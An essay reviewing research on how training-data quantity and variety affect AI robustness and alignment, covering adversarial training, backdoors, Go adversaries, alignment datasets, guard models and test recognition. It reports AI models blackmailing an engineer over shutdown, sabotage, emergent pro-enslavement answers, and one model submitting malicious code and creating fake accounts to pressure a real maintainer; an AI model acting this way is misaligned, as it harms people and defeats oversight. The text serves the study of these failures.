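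Bad estimates of regret can also misdirect the search. In the maze with keys and chests, ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent that keeps gathering keys wastes time. With so few chests, the agent rarely gets a high reward by luck, so its best reward so far is well below what is possible. Its estimated regret is therefore small in the levels where its true regret is large. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. ACCEL's greater freedom to alter levels seems to have been a disadvantage, because it could move further towards levels whose regret only looked high.

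Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels and that developers can train in them. This limitation is more serious outside games. A program can check whether a mouse has reached its cheese anywhere in a maze. For an office assistant, people may be least sure how to score the answer in the unusual cases where what the user wants differs from what the user usually asks for. If the reward favours the proxy in those cases, regret will be low and the search will miss the problem.

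### Number, variety or the right tasks

The lava grid experiments give the strongest evidence that agents need more training environments, rather than more varied ones, to behave safely. The training and test grids came from the same source, the danger was always the same, and the earlier experiments suggest that ten times as many grids might have been enough. But the blocker prevented many of the catastrophes without any new grids. The diabetes agents needed variety, or some substitute for it, because the right treatment depends on patient features that stayed constant during training.

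The goal an agent learns depends most on the share of training tasks that distinguish the intended goal from its proxies. If 100 of 100,000 levels are distinguishing, the share is 0.1%, and adding a million more levels from the same source doesn't change it. Adding 11,000 distinguishing levels raises it to 10%, which was about the share that domain randomisation needed in the harder mazes. Replacing 9,900 ordinary levels with distinguishing ones also raises it to 10%, without increasing the total.

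On this evidence, learning the right goal doesn't inherently take more tasks than learning the skills, but it does take tasks that separate the right goal from the wrong one. Developers who measure only competence may have no reason to include those tasks, because an agent trained without them can learn the wrong goal and still score almost as well. Adding them takes little effort when developers already know which two goals to separate, as the CoinRun researchers did. Otherwise, developers also have to search for the tasks, and so far that search has worked reliably only in small mazes where a program could calculate the best possible score.

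## Has more data closed the robustness gap in practice?

Like regret-based training, adversarial training concentrates on the cases where a system does worst. Researchers have run it on hundreds of millions of images, so image classification offers the best evidence on how much of the robustness gap more data can close.

Much of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks that can change every pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%. An ordinary network on the leaderboard is right 94.78% of the time without an attack and 0.0% with one. An adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.04% under attack, and the best entry as of April 2026 scores 73.71%. That is a large improvement, but still 21 points below the ordinary network's accuracy without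 an attack.

### Training on generated photographs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading entry for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which examines how robustness depends on data, model size and image quality. Schmidt and colleagues' experiments had used at most CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators trained on CIFAR-10 to produce 300 million new labelled images. They measured quality by how closely the statistics of the generated images matched those of real photographs, and deliberately made some lower-quality datasets by running a generator for fewer steps.

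They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images each. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once, so a longer run meant more data and not just more repetition. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which combines performance with and without an attack. For images of perfect quality, the formula is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images.

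The first term is the loss from the network's limited size, and the second is the loss from limited data. Both shrink slowly, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The last term remains no matter how large N and D become. With the best generator in the study, it is 0.56 instead of 0.48.

Bartoldson and colleagues also give a formula for converting loss into accuracy, which can be used to work out how much each resource could add. Their best network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. The formula gives it a robust accuracy of about 74%, very close to the measured score.

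| Change to the leading network | Robust accuracy from the fitted formula |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Unlimited parameters, same images | 78% |
| Unlimited images of the same quality | 79% |
| Unlimited parameters and images | 84% |
| Unlimited parameters and perfect images | 90% |

On these figures, more images of the same kind would make up only five or six points of the network's 26-point shortfall. A larger network would add about four and better images about six, while the last ten would be unattainable. Image quality may also depend partly on data, since a generator trained on more real photographs would probably produce more realistic images.

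Even the reachable points would take an impractical amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, even with unlimited perfect data. By their formula, the best use of that much computation would involve tens of trillions of images. Part of the reason is that adversarial training attacks each image repeatedly before the network learns from it, so each step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

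Robustness also depends on how developers divide computation between network size and training data. The previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network less than a third of its size on more images, and beat it by about one percentage point.

### Ordinary accuracy improves as well

The formula describes only WideResNets, one family of image networks, and a different kind of network has since done slightly better. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. It reached 74.97% accuracy under attack and 95.76% without an attack.

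In one experiment, they isolated the effect of data by training the same network for the same length of time and varying only the share of generated images. When trained only on CIFAR-10's own photographs, the network was right 77% of the time without an attack and 57% of the time with one. When 90% of its training images came from a pool of 50 million generated ones, these figures rose to 94% and 74%. Both ordinary and robust accuracy improved by about 17 points, so the gap between them stayed at about 20 points.

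Vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data, but WideResNets show a similar pattern. RobustBench lists two WideResNets trained with the same method, one on CIFAR-10 alone and a slightly smaller one on CIFAR-10 plus 20 million generated images. The model trained with generated images had higher robust accuracy (67.73% versus 57.09%) and higher ordinary accuracy (92.16% versus 85.31%). The gap between ordinary and robust accuracy was only slightly smaller, at 24 points compared with 28.

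In practice, robustness has needed far more training images than ordinary accuracy. An ordinary network reaches 94.78% accuracy with 50,000 photographs. Adversarially trained networks have needed tens of millions of images to reach about the same accuracy without an attack, and their accuracy is still about 20 points lower under attack.

It is less clear that robustness itself creates this need for data. In self-training the extra images are new, but these generators learned from CIFAR-10's own photographs, so their images can add little information about the world. In the sense that matters for the lower bounds, the sample barely grew, yet robust accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points in these comparisons. Much of the apparent need for data must therefore come from how inefficiently adversarial training uses the photographs it has. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier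 Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that more generated images still help, but that networks gain further in both standard and robust accuracy if they also learn from a generator's internal representations of images.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The predicted limit of 90% might be an artefact of the formula, and a second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted puts it nearer 87%. To test whether the limit was real, they looked at the images their best network misclassified under attack, which were 2,629 of the 10,000 in the test. Three members of the team tried to classify these altered images and got about 64% right on average. If people would also get every other altered image right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

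Some of the altered images no longer matched their labels. One altered horse, for example, looked like a dog, and a classifier that called it a dog would arguably be right. The researchers judged 727 images invalid for reasons like this. The test uses the corrupted-input definition of robust error, so it still scores these images by their original labels, and more data can't fix the resulting errors.

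Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%. These images therefore account for much of the ceiling, but a gap of 17 points remains. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the attack targeted only the network.

A robustness score can also fall when somebody finds a better attack. One modification raised the leading network's score to 75.28% under the standard attacks, but attacks adapted to the modification reduced it to 73.10%, below the original network's score. Four older defences on the leaderboard have ordinary accuracies of 89% or more but robust accuracies below 2%. But the scores of plain adversarial training have barely changed under further attacks, so most of the rise from 44% to 74% seems to be real.

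### Larger collections of images

The gap is wider when there are more categories. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the best network on RobustBench is right 75.22% of the time without an attack and 42.66% with one.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked at a far larger scale than these experiments, training a billion-parameter network on about a billion captioned images from the web. Against alterations half as large as those permitted for CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous best. It also beat earlier networks by 13 to 14 points on two types of alteration that it hadn't trained against. But the largest earlier networks had about 200 million parameters, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from more data and how much from a larger network.

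*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) estimated the effects of data and model size separately by comparing 36 existing models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2%, while ten times as many parameters reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images also did better than models trained on far larger collections. The tests used changes such as random noise, masks and shifts of style, and the models differed in more than size and data, so we can infer little from these figures about how much data a model needs to withstand the worst possible alteration.

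### Language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the most systematic study of this kind on language models. They mostly tested classifiers, such as spam filters, because a successful attack on a classifier is easy to detect. They took models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task. The attacks added a short piece of text to the input, and the researchers counted how often this made a model misclassify an input it had previously classified correctly.

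Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. On spam, though, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly, so competence at this task required neither a large model nor much data. The Pythia models all learned from the same collection of text, so these comparisons vary model size but not general training data.

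Adversarial training worked quickly and took few examples. In each round, the researchers added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. By then the pool held 1,000 attacked examples, a twentieth of the number used to teach the task. Further rounds reduced the success rate to below 5% for models of every size. Making these classifiers robust to a known attack took no more data than teaching them the task.

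Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation, because each example takes more computation to process. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the results for the Pythia models and found that the computation needed to push attack success below 10% grows as N^0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computation. If computation per example is proportional to N, it would need only about 40% as many examples. This is a rough estimate, partly because the training recipe varied with model size.

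Attackers can change what they do, which is the harder problem. Models trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker moved the added text a little, but no model of any size resisted reliably when the attacker moved it much further.

Attackers can also use more computation. For every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, the attack succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their computation. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If the trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computation than defending it. Nobody knows whether it will continue, or whether it also applies to general-purpose assistants. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that larger ones took more computation to attack, but their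 robustness didn't necessarily increase to the same degree. The benefit of size also differed between types of attack.

Canale's own experiments show how much safety training depends on having the right kind of example, which requires knowing what to train against. Canale planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the behaviour. Safety training by someone who didn't know the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes.

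### More computation at answer time

Some models become more robust without any further training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*) let two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, use more computation to reason before answering. The success rate of a variety of attacks fell, in many cases towards zero. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks, so a lack of training data can't fully explain why the models failed when they reasoned less.

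Longer reasoning does not always improve robustness, and its benefit depends on what the attacker can access. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. But when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Training data may still matter too, because *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) links the benefit of extra computation to how robust the model already is and how closely the attacked inputs resemble its training data.

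### Superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers and chat models still make many ordinary mistakes, so one might expect systems to become robust once they are good enough at their tasks. Go is a favourable test of this because the best programs play far better than any human. They learn by playing against themselves, so developers can generate as many training games as they are willing to pay for. An attacker can make only legal moves. Robustness also doesn't fundamentally conflict with skill, because a move that loses to an attacker is a bad move.

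Earlier researchers had nevertheless trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it steers KataGo into a type of position that the program misjudges. People can easily learn to recognise and counter this strategy. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to protect KataGo.

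KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence, starting some of the practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions typical of the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But after Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computation as the defence, it won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. They also trained another adversary, which won 91% of games by exploiting a completely different weakness.

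The second defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, the program learned to beat the latest adversary, which then learned to beat the improved program. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries in most games. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, won 81% of games against it. Letting the program search eight times as many positions before each move cut this to 4%. But the last adversary from the arms race still won 42% of games when the program searched 128 times the original number of positions.

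For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer and trained a new program from scratch. An adapted version of the original adversary beat it in 78% of games, so the type of network is probably not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with its own strengths and habits, so it may rarely see the positions it misjudges.

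The Go results therefore suggest that the programs' training lacked variety more than it lacked games, and an attacker who adapts can keep exploiting that. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on one strategy. The defended programs had trained on many examples of it, but learning to handle one variation didn't help them much with the next. People handle the same positions without difficulty, so there is no sign of a fixed limit like the one for altered photographs.

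Defending against any attack that stayed the same took little computation. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, provided that researchers find more efficient ways to produce a wide variety of them. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or letting the program keep learning after release so that attackers no longer face a fixed program.

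## How much and how varied must the alignment data of language models be?

The Go programs learned only from games against themselves, whereas a language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. Much of that text is about how people should behave, so a pretrained model may already represent most of what its developers want to teach it about good conduct. Alignment might then take much less data than competence did. Other researchers expect alignment to need more data, and the disagreement predates most of the relevant experiments.

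### Two opposite expectations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that capabilities generalise further than alignment. When a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects it. These corrections all push towards the same answers, because they all come from the same world. Training does not correct goals in this way. Many different goals lead to good behaviour on the training tasks, and training rewards them all equally, even if some would lead to terrible behaviour elsewhere.

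His colleague Nate Soares drew a similar conclusion from human evolution in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022). Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and gave them appetites for food and sex that helped them do so. When their descendants learned to reason, they didn't adopt the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children. Soares expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point extend quickly to many new fields, and that its good behaviour will prove shallow and won't carry over. This would be goal misgeneralisation on a much larger scale than in CoinRun.

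Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He reasoned that people write a great deal about what they value, so a model learns human values as a by-product of learning to predict text. Judging an outcome is also easier than achieving it. Someone who could never run a hospital can still see that a hospital is badly run if it neglects its patients. Millidge noted that models at the time were good at judging descriptions of outcomes but were poor agents. Agents have improved greatly since then, so this observation is out of date, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

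Millidge disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares less than it seems. They accept that a capable system would understand what people value, but doubt that training would make it act on that understanding. Millidge's argument is mostly about the understanding itself, so the main question is how hard it is to make a system act on what it understands.

The finite-class bound shows how each side could be right. Suppose that pretraining leaves a model able to play 1,000 different characters, and that alignment training only has to select one that behaves well. Then 991 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, however complicated the characters are. But if a good character and a bad one behave identically on the kind of example in the training set, adding more examples of that kind won't help training select the good one.

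### A few hundred examples

The first results suggested that models need little safety data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained open models to follow instructions and found that including a few hundred demonstrations of safe answers, about 3% of the training set, made the models substantially safer. Too many of these demonstrations made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

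Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) went further in *LIMA*, training a large model on only 1,000 examples of good answers, just 13 of which dealt with harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested single answers to chat messages and a 20% failure rate would be far too high for a modern product.

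Small amounts of data can also make a model worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security hole the user hadn't asked for. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none. Training on the same code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned what sort of assistant to be as well as how to write insecure code.

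For the same amount of training, repeating 500 distinct examples had a weaker effect than using 6,000, so variety mattered even here. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment.

These findings fit the idea that training selects among characters the model can already play. But if a few hundred examples can restore good behaviour and a few thousand can destroy it, alignment is also easy to lose. Developers then have to consider what all their training data implies about the model's character, including the large majority that isn't about safety.

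### Where chat training fell short

Early safety training took place almost entirely in chat. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that there is little reason to expect its effects to carry over to agents. A chat prompt usually describes a situation briefly and draws attention to the moral issue, whereas an agent has to find the issue in a stream of messages, files and web pages. An agent also acts through long sequences of small steps, each of which may look harmless, and reacts to the results. The software around it adds memory and planning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried out the same requests when acting as agents, though they concede that nobody knows how large this difference generally is for a given amount of training.

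Anthropic found the problem in its own Claude models. Its paper *Agentic misalignment* placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces where they could achieve their goals by harmful means. In the best-known scenario, models learned that the engineer about to shut them down was having an affair, and sometimes resorted to blackmail.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause of such behaviour was a gap in Claude 4's alignment data, rather than alignment training accidentally rewarding it or capability training having bad side effects. The vast majority of that data consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. When the model faced a dilemma as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it learned in pretraining, where many stories about AI are science fiction in which the AI often behaves badly. One piece of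 evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

### What filled the gap

The researchers then compared several kinds of extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4. They measured its average rate of misconduct in three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
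|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| The same sort of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is the most surprising, because training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant turning down temptations very similar to those in the tests removed only a third of the misconduct. For the data in the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to be open about its uncertainty, and deleted them before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both datasets, but it explained its values more often in the third row's data.

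In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma rather than the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. This data worked as well as a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. It also generalised better. On an older, broader set of automated checks, the model trained on advice showed less misaligned behaviour overall than the models trained on either set of test-like dilemmas.

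Anthropic had trained a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas similar to the test scenarios. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the newer kinds of training. Someone who looked only at the blackmail test would have overestimated the effect of Sonnet 4.5's training.

Three million tokens is very little data for a language model, but producing the advice data took more work than that figure suggests. Claude drafted each prompt, reviewed it, wrote an answer and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. Without the final rewrite, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The rewrite could have improved the answers in many ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that explaining the reasons made the difference.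 The researchers also tried many versions of their datasets and kept the ones that worked, and the token count excludes the versions they discarded.

They then tried to change what the model had learned in pretraining. They trained it on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them specifically about blackmail. These experiments started from a less aligned model, and a large set of such documents and stories cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

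Finally, the researchers varied the reinforcement learning itself. They added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary chat exercises, without changing the user's request. The tools were never useful for the request, so the exercises still didn't resemble an agent's work. Even so, misconduct in the three tests fell noticeably faster during training. The effect was small, and it is interesting mainly because the change took so little work.

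Kutasov and colleagues also argue that alignment data that was once broad enough may not stay that way, since AI companies are rapidly increasing the number and variety of environments used to train capabilities. On this account, no fixed amount of alignment data is sufficient, because the amount needed grows with the range of things a model learns to do. Later work at Anthropic is consistent with this. After the progress on blackmail, researchers who explored other simulated workplaces found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human stand-in.

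### SIGMA

*Teaching Claude Why* describes one company's models, trained on private data. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) got similar results with an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, without help from a stronger model. They gave Qwen a document describing good behaviour, adapted partly from Claude's constitution, and a short list of subject areas and possible dangers. Qwen used these to write 935 outlines of difficult situations, then developed each into several pairs of prompts, for a total of 14,274 prompts.

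The two prompts in a pair are almost the same but differ in one fact that changes the right answer, such as whether the agent has authorisation. A model that refuses everything suspicious gets one of them wrong, and a model that always does as it is told gets the other wrong. Each pair therefore separates the intended behaviour from two obvious proxies, like the distinguishing tasks in the maze experiments. The model also wrote the marking criteria, generated 16 answers to each prompt with the document in view, and was trained on the best.

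The model was trained only on single answers to described dilemmas, but it also behaved better as an agent. In the scenarios from *Agentic misalignment*, its average rate of unethical action fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests that require tools, its harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100, while its score on harmless versions of the same tasks hardly changed. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument, since it shows that chat training can carry over to agents, though whether it does seems to depend on what the chats contain.

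Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of data, which is rare in this literature. They kept the same 935 outlines and changed how many pairs of prompts the model wrote from each.

| Pairs per outline | Prompts (at most) | Unethical action | AgentHarm score | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 79.1% | 22.6 | 56.6% |
| 1 | 1,870 | 9.8% | 16.0 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 3,740 | 1.1% | 16.3 | 17.1% |
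| 4 | 7,480 | 3.3% | 15.9 | 17.1% |
| 8 | 14,274 | 3.8% | 14.8 | 19.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first one or two pairs. After that, more prompts made little difference, although the AgentHarm score was still far from zero. So the remaining harm probably doesn't come from a shortage of this kind of example. The experiment doesn't show how much variety the model needed, because the outlines stayed the same throughout. Training on 90 or 9,000 outlines would have tested that.

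Other comparisons suggest that content matters more than quantity. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on about 1,900 examples from STAR-1 (an existing set of carefully selected safety examples) and a companion set. The rate of unethical action was still 27.2%, compared with 9.8% after training on SIGMA's smallest dataset, which was about the same size. The researchers also had the model write 14,976 prompts directly, without outlines or pairs, and trained it on answers that reasoned about the document. The rate was then 11.6%, no better than with SIGMA's smallest dataset, even though there were about eight times as many prompts.

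A version of the document with only the titles of its principles worked less well than the full text. But a version with detailed rules did about as well as one that explained the values behind them. This qualifies the conclusion from *Teaching Claude Why* that models need to learn reasons. They may need detail, and giving reasons is one way to provide it.

SIGMA offers some support for Millidge. The original model behaved unethically in most runs when acting as an agent, but it judged conduct well enough to train itself to behave much better. Its knowledge of good conduct must have come mostly from earlier training, because the experiment added only the document, the list and some instructions. Much of the gain depends on the model reasoning before it acts. With reasoning switched off, the trained model behaved unethically in 38.4% of runs, compared with 84.0% for the original.

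The largest improvement was measured on only three scenarios, which had been public for more than a year. A model that judges its own answers can also reinforce its misreadings of the document, and its training scores wouldn't reveal this.

### Training on more kinds of failure

If both the amount and the kind of data matter, a natural plan is to collect examples of as many kinds of failure as possible and hope that the model learns what they have in common. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this plan on guard models, which read an AI system's conversations and flag unsafe ones. Guard models only have to judge, which is the easier job by Millidge's argument.

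Commercial guard models have already been trained on most known failures, so it is hard to find one that wasn't in their training data. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. They set each model to flag 1% of safe conversations. A mid-sized one, built on Gemma 2 9B, caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the kinds included in training, but on average only 31% across the seven kinds left out. It caught none of the insecure code, which came from the dataset Betley and colleagues used to corrupt GPT-4o.

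They then added other kinds of failure to the training data and tested each guard model on a kind it hadn't seen. A guard model could improve simply because a kind it trained on resembles the one it is tested on, as with two forms of deception about software tools. To separate this effect from any benefit of variety, the researchers compared six guard models, each trained on one additional kind, with a single guard model trained on all six kinds. The group of six was counted as catching a failure if any of its models flagged it.

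| Unseen kind of failure | No additional kinds | Any of six guard models | One model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret use of tools | 3% | 24% | 41% |
| Scheming | 37% | 58% | 82% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 1% | 28% | 31% |
| Extreme flattery | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Manipulating the user | 83% | 91% | 89% |
| Jailbreaks | 46% | 69% | 61% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 0.4% | 2% |

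Training a single guard model on all six kinds of misbehaviour clearly helped it detect secret tool use and scheming, but helped little or not at all with the others. The results also varied by model. With Qwen2.5 32B, the single guard model caught only 7% of lies about tools, while the six separate ones caught 28%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on variety alone.

That seems right, but the comparison is slightly biased against variety. Each of the six guard models may flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, which gives them an advantage over the single model. A developer would probably care more about the difference between the first and last columns. Across all six base models in the study, training on the other kinds raised the detection rate for the unseen kind in 37 of 42 cases. Variety usually helped, but nobody could have predicted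 how much from the number of kinds alone, and some failures still went almost undetected.

A few examples of the right kind can be very effective. Feng and colleagues improved detection by adding a second check that flags any conversation unlike the training data. The check initially flagged 98% of harmless conversations in Swahili, but only 8% after they added 20 Swahili conversations to its training data. Twenty examples were enough because the researchers already knew which kind was missing.

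### Does the model lack knowledge or disposition?

More examples of harmful conduct would help a model that can't recognise harm, but they might do little for one that recognises harm and proceeds anyway. An incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusual chance to see which problem a model had.

UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures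 in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed this case with simulated tools. In long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

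With about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it attacked just as often as before. Even with 16 pieces, it attacked in every replay. Five of six other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

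So the model could state the relevant knowledge when asked, but it may not have used it during the task. Unlike the question, the task did nothing to draw attention to harm. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the models may not have considered harm at all, which is a different fault from considering it and disregarding it.

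Inattention can't explain everything, though. Mythos 5 often justified its attack with poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but any human programmer who uses Claude might have such a file. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, whereas ignorance alone would probably have produced some errors in both directions. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning here reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue.

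In another test, the researchers added a section to the summary instructing the model not to attack. It then attacked in three of 25 replays. That is alarming given an explicit prohibition, but the instruction usually prevented the attack, which 16 pieces of evidence had failed to do. Mythos 5 could usually stop when told to, but it didn't reliably work out for itself that it should. The customer-records agent also had no written rules, but it had to infer them from examples, whereas Mythos 5 could already state the relevant principle when asked.

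Kutasov and colleagues found a milder form of the same gap. Models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what a document says about good conduct more fully than it adopts those views.

These results suggest that both sides of the older dispute were partly right. Millidge was right that models would be able to judge harm, and Yudkowsky and Soares were right that this ability might not govern what models do. The replays don't settle whether alignment or capabilities generalise further, because they can't show how the gap arose. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of that training to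 check. If they are right, more chats about which actions are harmful would probably add little. Examples of an agent giving up a promising approach because it notices a problem midway through a difficult task seem more likely to help. No published experiment has measured how many such examples would be needed.

### When models recognise a test

Most of these measurements could mislead because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic had already reported in *Agentic misalignment* that the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

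If models can recognise tests, it is harder to estimate how much alignment data is enough. Suppose that misconduct in a set of test scenarios falls from 20% to 2% after extra training. The training may have improved the model's conduct everywhere, or it may have taught the model to recognise artificial dilemmas, and the score would be the same in both cases. Kutasov and colleagues reduced one form of the problem by experimenting on models whose pretraining ended before the blackmail scenario became public. But a model can also recognise a test from its general style, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this might affect their results too.

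It is also harder to compare older and newer models when some of them recognise the simulation. Claude Opus 5.5, the newest of the seven Claude and GPT models, never attacked in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned a possible test of its alignment. They excluded another recent model, GPT-6 Astra, from these comparisons because it recognised the simulation too often for its behaviour to be informative.

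Bad behaviour in a test that the model recognises is harder to dismiss than good behaviour. An attack can still matter when the model believes its victims are simulated, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated in the original incident, when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.
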